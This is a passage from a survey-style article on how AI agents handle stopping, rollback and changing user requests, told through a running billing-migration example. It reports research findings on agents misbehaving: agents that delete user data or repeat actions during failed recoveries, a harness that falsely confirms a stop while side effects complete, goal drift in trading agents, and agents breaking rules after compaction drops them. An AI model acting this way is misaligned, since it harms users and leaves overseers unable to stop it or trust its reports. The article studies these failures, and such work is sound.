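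A rollback that works correctly can still erase other people's work. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, and then a colleague edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the colleague's edit in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. The tests were small and the researchers chose them to expose problems, but an agent could check whether a file has changed since its own edit before restoring it.

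Zhai and colleagues propose that when a new requirement conflicts with completed work, an agent should go back to just before the earliest conflicting action that it can't exactly undo. With simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps. They prove that, under certain assumptions, returning to this point requires the least work. But the method undoes everything after that point, so it might cancel a hotel booking that was still fine. The proof doesn't show that this takes less work than undoing only the conflicting steps.

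Agents can also do harm when they try to recover from a failure. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines recorded runs from AppWorld in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. Of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery. Adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample puts the rate at about 24.6%. The agent repeated something it had already done in 20 of the 30 cases, deleted the user's data in four, and made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, in six. Most of the runs involved older models, and nearly all the confirmed failures happened in a shopping app. Some of the new mistakes might have happened even without the failure.

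A common way to prevent repeated operations is to give each one an identifier, so that the service recognises a second attempt and returns the first result. In a small trial with gpt-oss-20b, this didn't noticeably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier when it tried again. Identifiers also don't help when the agent places a wrong order only once.

### Choosing where to stop

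Stopping an agent has to stop everything it has started. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a test in which someone interrupted a 30-second command. The harness immediately returned the message "aborted before completion", but in all three attempts the command kept running and completed its side effect. If this happened during the import, the manager could press stop, see a confirmation, and still have the emails go out. The agent's own report may be no more reliable, as AgentAbstain's cases of post-hoc abstention showed.

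*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) describes similar confusion in public incidents with coding agents. Some users saw an error for a change that had succeeded, and others had scheduled tasks that kept running past their limit. The paper recommends that software confirm a stop with a lasting change of state and distinguish completed actions from cancelled ones.

The EU's AI Act refers to a stop button that lets a system "come to a halt in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that whether an agent can do this depends on which part someone stops and what survives at each step. For example, stopping the model won't stop a program it has already launched. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and it makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible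 for reverting the effects when necessary. Few systems offer this yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

Transactions give an agent natural places to stop. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) proves, for its model of an agent system, that if each update takes effect entirely or not at all, restarting after a stop never leaves a partial update. The billing agent could therefore stop safely between two account merges, but not in the middle of one.

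Stopping between two imports can be safe for the database but not for the firm, because it leaves the customers split between two systems. It is better to stop just before the first import. If the manager asks the agent to stop later, it should start no new imports and report exactly which customers have moved, so that the manager can decide whether to finish the job or bring those customers back.

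## Intent drift: when the user's wishes change or the agent's goal shifts

The office manager has decided to leave out closed accounts, so the billing agent has to remove records it has already cleaned, and the work it did on them is wasted. If it removes them but still expects 2,000 records at the end, it is still partly following the old request. Researchers have called both the user's change of mind and the agent's use of the old request intent drift. They also use the term when an agent strays from its task without any new message.

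### Three meanings of one term

| | What has moved | In the billing job | What could alert the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed wishes | What the user wants | The manager drops the closed accounts | The manager's message |
| Stale intent | Nothing new, but a replaced or withdrawn wish still affects the work | The closed accounts are still in the import file | Comparing the file with the message |
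| Goal drift | What the agent is working towards | The agent spends Friday tidying addresses while the move waits | No particular event |

Goal drift is the hardest of these to catch because nothing happens to prompt a question. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal through actions that may each look reasonable. For example, the billing agent corrects wrong addresses because the new system needs correct records. Then it standardises street abbreviations, looks up missing postcodes and starts on the phone numbers. As with small departures from an approved plan, the agent would notice the shift only by comparing its current work with Tuesday's request.

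*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two causes of goal drift. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from what the model later reads, as when an agent no longer has the instruction to keep the old system running. In binding drift, the intention is still there but the model loses track of what the intention refers to, as when an agent has the instruction but confuses the old system with the new one. Repeating the instruction may not help in the second case.

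### A new message halfway through

Changed wishes are the easiest kind to study, since an experimenter can decide when the message arrives. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built InterruptBench from 165 web tasks on sites such as a shop, a map and a forum. A language model split each task into an opening request and a later message, which could be one of three kinds:

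- an addition, which supplies a missing detail
- a revision, which corrects a mistake
- a retraction, which withdraws a detail

The opening request and the later message together had to mean the same as the original task, and the right answer had to depend on the message. The researchers first ran the agent on the opening request alone, then replayed that run and inserted the message 60% of the way through.

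The table gives results for additions, calculated from the paper's counts. The last column compares the text the model generated with the text it generated when no message came.

| Model | Solved without the message | Solved with it | Extra text generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3% | 55.2% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.3% | 44.2% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 38.2% | 44% |
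| DeepSeek V3.1 | 11.5% | 29.7% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 8.5% | 26.7% | 13% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.5% | 21.8% | 3% |

The message changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model, so it mostly added deliberation. Haiku generated the most extra tokens on tasks it failed with or without the message, about 2,600 per task. Agents that adapted usually did so within about ten actions.

Revisions led to similar success rates for the Claude models, between 37% and 54%, compared with under 5% without the message. Haiku and Sonnet also wrote slightly less when they received the correction, perhaps because it ended a search for something that didn't exist. Retractions made less difference to the success rate and mainly let agents finish sooner.

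These results show that agents use new information, but not how much the interruption itself lowers performance. Measuring that would require runs that had the complete request from the start, and Zou and colleagues compare interrupted runs only with runs that never got the message. Some of Opus 4.5's 45% failure rate must come from the difficulty of the web tasks, and newer models may be better at both the tasks and handling interruptions.

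In another test, the researchers split the missing information over up to three messages. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with all three. This rise is mostly to be expected, since each message contains something the agent needs. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 21.2% with two messages to 20.6% with three. The paper presents this as later updates interfering with earlier ones, but the difference is one task out of 165.

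In one recorded failure of stale intent, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university and had already filled in a starting point when the user said to start from Randyland, an art museum. An agent in this position might acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the web form, and so report times for the wrong journey. To succeed, it has to edit the field and recalculate the route before reporting the times. The billing agent likewise has to change the import file, because agreeing with the manager doesn't remove any closed accounts from it.

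### Requests that build on earlier work

Software users often refine a request after trying the result. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle this with FeatureLoop, a set of 61 coding tasks with two to eight stages each. The researchers separate new requests from failure reports. A user of a drawing program might make a new request for connecting lines that follow a shape when someone drags it. If a line then stays where it was, telling the agent so is a failure report, because the user's wishes haven't changed.

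Twelve models worked on every task in three ways, always with the same final requirements.

| | Everything requested at the start | Requests arrive one at a time | Requests one at a time, with failure reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| Average of all 12 | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

Agents did better when they learned the requirements later, but each new request also gave them another session to work on the code, while an agent with the full list had only one. So the comparison doesn't suggest that users should hold back what they already know.

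Agents were fairly good at handling new requests. When a request contained information they couldn't have had earlier, they implemented the new behaviour on the first attempt in 77.3% of cases. Repairing failures was harder. Only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first became fully correct within the two corrections the researchers allowed.

That figure counts stages, not individual faults. A stage passes only if everything requested so far works, so one fault that an agent can't fix makes every later stage fail too. The figure therefore doesn't mean that agents ignore five out of six complaints. Still, 20.9% of successful repairs left some other stated requirement unmet, and 11.4% of requirements that had been working failed at a later check. In three-quarters of the runs that ended in failure, the agent hadn't tested what the user would do, or had tested a convenient substitute.

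FeatureLoop's requirements only accumulate, whereas users in *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also withdraw some. *EvoCode-Bench* has 26 coding tasks with 227 rounds in total, and every task includes at least one correction and one request that conflicts with an earlier one. Earlier requirements stay in force unless the user explicitly replaces them.

The researchers tested 13 agents in two ways. In the single-round test, an agent starts each round from a correct reference version of the earlier work. In the multi-round test, it builds on its own work and stops at the first failed round, scoring zero for the rest. A round counts if any of four attempts gets that far.

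| Agent | Single-round score | Multi-round score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 44.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9 | 36.2 |

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the state of the agent's own earlier work. The scoring rule could also produce a large gap by itself. Take a nine-round task and an agent that passes each round with probability 0.8, however it did the earlier ones. Its expected score on one attempt is

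$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} 0.8^{\,i} \approx 38\% .$$

If its four attempts fail independently, the best-of-four score is about 76%. If it fails the same rounds every time, the score stays at 38%. Opus 4.6's score of 44 could therefore come from a few rounds that it reliably fails.

Comparing the kinds of request gives clearer evidence that agents struggle when users change their wishes. In the early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of requests that extended the software, 31.9% of those that corrected it and 25.0% of those that conflicted with an earlier request. Missed requirements caused most failures among all the agents. Mid-ranked agents also tended to leave old behaviour in the code after the user had asked to replace it.

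### Old wishes that stay in play

Stale intent is harder to measure than a missed request, because a wrong answer can have many causes. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, deal with this by planting wishes that the user later takes back. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, treats what the user wants as a set of separate goals $G$, which each message can change in one of three ways:

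$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Add}(g):&\quad G_{t+1} = G_t \cup \{g\} \\
\text{Delete}(g):&\quad G_{t+1} = G_t \setminus \{g\} \\
\text{Replace}(g, g'):&\quad G_{t+1} = (G_t \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}
\end{aligned}
$$

Dropping the closed accounts is a replacement, because "move every customer" becomes "move every customer with an open account". Moving the deadline from Friday to Monday would be another.

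The researchers took tasks with known answers, such as maths problems, database queries and short programs, and turned each into a conversation in which a simulated user tried out alternatives and then withdrew them. They kept a withdrawn alternative only if following it would change whether the answer passed. The harder versions contained more withdrawn alternatives. The table shows the share of 125 tasks that earned full credit.

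| Model | Final request given directly | Easy conversation | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 44.8% | 31.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| HY3 | 59.2% | 32.8% | 30.4% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2% | 28.8% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 36.8% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
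| GLM 5.2 | 57.6% | 36.8% | 30.4% | 23.2% |

In the hard conversations, every model solved fewer than half as many tasks as it did with a direct request.

Harder conversations are also longer, so the models might have lost track of a long exchange. As a control, the simulated user gave the final request in the first message and then confirmed for the same number of turns that nothing had changed. The average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.734 in this control, compared with 0.778 for a single direct request and 0.469 for the conversations with changes. Length alone therefore explains little of the loss.

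In the control, the model received the whole task at once, while in the changing conversations it received the task in pieces. Earlier research cited in the paper found that models lose track of tasks that arrive gradually, so the gap between 0.734 and 0.469 probably combines this effect with that of the abandoned wishes. The transcripts also suggest that abandoned wishes don't explain the whole gap. When the user deleted a goal, the models often left it out, and a common error in one group of tasks was to put a replacement value in the wrong place, which is closer to binding drift.

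Zhang and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with StateForge, a system that keeps a list of the requirements still in force, updates it after each message, and shows it to the model before the model answers. StateForge also deletes conclusions that depended on a requirement the user has withdrawn. This matters for the billing agent, which may have written "expect 2,000 records" in its notes on Tuesday. The user never withdraws that line, but it is wrong once the closed accounts are excluded.

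| Method, on the medium conversations | Average score |
|---|---|
| Summarising the history as it grows | 0.354 |
| The conversation alone | 0.367 |
| A two-stage method of shortening the history | 0.392 |
| StateForge's list of active requirements | 0.467 |
| A perfectly accurate list | 0.549 |

Even with the perfect list, the score stayed well below the 0.778 for a direct request. The model could still see the old conversation, and in SWE-Shift, removing old dialogue was often the most useful kind of help. It's also unclear whether the list caused the improvement, because in a separate comparison, simpler recaps that used as many model calls and as much text matched StateForge within the margin of error.

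A user can do something similar by writing out the final request in full. In a test of 100 tasks with live tools, changes in the simulated user's wishes lowered the partial-credit score by 0.103, but the gap disappeared when the user restated everything at the end. The billing agent could draft the restatement itself, and the manager could check it in seconds: "I'm now moving open accounts only, by Friday, and leaving the old system on. Is that right?"

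### Drift without a new instruction

The early measurements of goal drift come from a simulated investment firm. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told agents to run a portfolio for a single goal, either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. Each stock suited only one of the two. The researchers then compared the agent with a baseline run in which nothing pulled it the other way:

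$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e) .$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks matching its goal in the baseline run, and $\phi_e$ is the same share in the test run. If the agent put 80% of the money into matching stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, its drift score is 0.2.

In one test, agents told either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions received news stories and emails arguing for the other goal, but no instruction to adopt it. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, the profit agents scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and the emissions agents scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to pursue its one goal and ignore the other, reduced drift considerably.

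In another test, the agent had to pursue profit first to build up funds, then return to cutting emissions. Much as with the billing agent's address problem, a means to the goal can replace the goal. Agents drifted more when the first phase lasted longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost unaffected after 64.

Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. An agent might buy the right stocks with new money but fail to sell the old ones. Someone who checks only the agent's latest actions would miss this, because each new purchase is correct.

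To look for a cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with a meaningless block of text of the same length, and this usually reduced drift a lot. When they filled the first phase with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies, drift increased. They concluded that agents copy patterns in their own history, but called the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

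The pressure in these experiments was also unusually strong. Once an agent had deviated, it received news stories praising its new strategy. An ordinary office agent might get no such encouragement, so the scores are weak evidence of how often goal drift happens in practice.

Newer models resist the pressure itself much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test, and every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had the newer models take over a portfolio from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal.

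GPT-4o mini also played a 32-round phase with a temporary goal. After that phase, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others again spent new money correctly but kept the old stocks. This failure came partly from unclear instructions, since GPT-5 mini did much better in the takeover test when the prompt stated that "the entire budget" included stocks it already held.

These findings matter whenever an agent continues another agent's work or its own work from the day before. A billing agent that starts Friday by reading a log full of address corrections may treat correcting addresses as its job.

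In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the agent's standing instructions after 15 rounds without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. This is stale intent, because the instructions had changed. In a separate test, agents had to order an emergency-room queue by putting insured patients first, and most recovered well from a predecessor's drift. The researchers counted an agent as drifting if it put the sickest patients first, although it may have been following an ethical preference rather than losing track of its goal. They acknowledge that the models' values may have affected these results.

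Asking an agent what it is working towards can catch some drift. In the 2025 experiments, models that drifted more were also more likely to name the wrong goal when asked. But several newer models could identify the right goal and still failed to act on it. A user checking the billing agent for drift should therefore also ask how many records are ready to import.

### What a summary leaves out

An agent can also lose part of its goal when its history becomes too long for the model to read at once. The harness then has a model summarize the history, discards the original text and continues from the summary. This is called compaction, and most coding tools do it in some form.

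In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 project decisions in an 88-turn conversation, mentioning each once in passing. Every decision departed from common practice. For example, the project would use Python 3.11 instead of 3.12 and retry a failed operation seven times instead of three. The researchers summarised the conversation, added more work, and summarised again.

| Rounds of compaction | Overall reduction in length | Decisions that survived intact |
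|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% |
| 1 | 9 times | 91% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% |

If every round had kept 91%, about 75% would have remained after three rounds. But the second round kept only about two-thirds of what remained after the first, so a test with one summary would have underestimated the loss from repeated rounds.

The model confidently used the ordinary default for each lost decision and didn't report that anything was missing. In a related test, the researchers asked the model directly about facts that a summary had dropped, and it answered that it no longer had them. On a real job, users have little reason to ask about a decision they assume the agent remembers.

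The exact percentages depend on a severe test. The conversation was artificial, the model summarised its own history, and shrinking it 31 times leaves little room for detail. The paper also promotes an alternative that stores each fact separately in a database. But another group's study of longer tasks found the same kind of loss.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and the tenth left out about two. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

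For the two models with the largest context windows, changing how early compaction began had no measurable effect on task scores. An agent can recover most of its progress by rereading its files, but a rule such as "don't touch the old system" may exist only in the conversation, where compaction can remove it. A benchmark that checks only the finished program won't detect this loss.

A missing rule doesn't always lead to a violation. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule and later asked them for something it prohibited. They never broke the rule while it was in their context, but they broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. Agents that had never been told the rule did the prohibited thing 47% of the time, so compaction undid much of the rule's effect but not all of it.

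The violation rate was 38% when the summary omitted the rule and 0% when the summary kept it. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. Summarizing caused far more violations of local rules, such as a $100 spending limit, than of rules against obviously harmful acts, which models tend to follow without being told.

Putting the rule back after every summary returned violations to 0% in these tests and added about 47 tokens. Rules also survived in the system message, a set of instructions that many harnesses don't compact. The office manager's limits could go there, or in a file that the harness adds back after each summary.

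However, a protected rule can become stale. If the harness keeps restoring Tuesday's request to move every customer, it will reintroduce the closed accounts after each summary. A person or program has to keep the protected text up to date with changes like Thursday's.

### When the user sees a deviation and says nothing

Suppose the new billing system has no field for staff notes about customers, and the agent leaves them out. It shows the manager 50 finished records on Thursday evening. The manager replies "Looks good" and doesn't mention the notes. Has the manager's intention changed?

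The reply could mean several things. The manager may have seen that the notes were gone and not cared, assumed that the agent would add them later, or looked only at the names and balances. Only in the first case has the manager accepted records without notes, and even then they may never have wanted the notes.

How much the silence tells the agent depends on how likely the manager was to notice. Say there is a 50% chance that the manager would mind losing the notes, and that a manager who minded would notice the gap 30% of the time and object whenever they noticed. After hearing no objection, the agent should put the chance that the manager minds at

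$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5} \approx 41\% .$$

The silence has lowered the chance only from 50% to 41%. If the agent had written "These records don't include the staff notes" above the preview, the manager might have noticed the omission 95% of the time, and the same reply would have lowered the chance to about 5%.

Reading more into the reply may be reasonable, because people often discover what they want by looking at a result, and an agent that held them to every word of the original request would be tiresome. In FeatureLoop, 85 of the 147 later groups of requirements depended on information or discoveries that weren't available earlier. The manager starting to send bills from the 50 records after reading the line about the notes would be much better evidence of acceptance than a quick reply. But FeatureLoop's users also made new requests after trying each version, so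 someone who raises no objection on Thursday may still raise one on Friday.

The silence is also risky because the agent may copy its own earlier behavior. The trading experiments suggest that some models would continue the pattern once the transcript contains 50 records without notes and no objections. The agent might then also drop the next field that doesn't fit. Its goal could shift from "a correct record for every customer" to "whatever the new system accepts" even if the manager's wishes stayed the same.

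The agent shouldn't treat the silence as a new instruction or as the renewed consent that a material change requires. It can keep preparing the other records, save the notes in a separate file, and list the omission as unsettled alongside the current request. Its next message to the manager can add: "The new system has no field for staff notes. I've saved them separately. Do you want them moved?"
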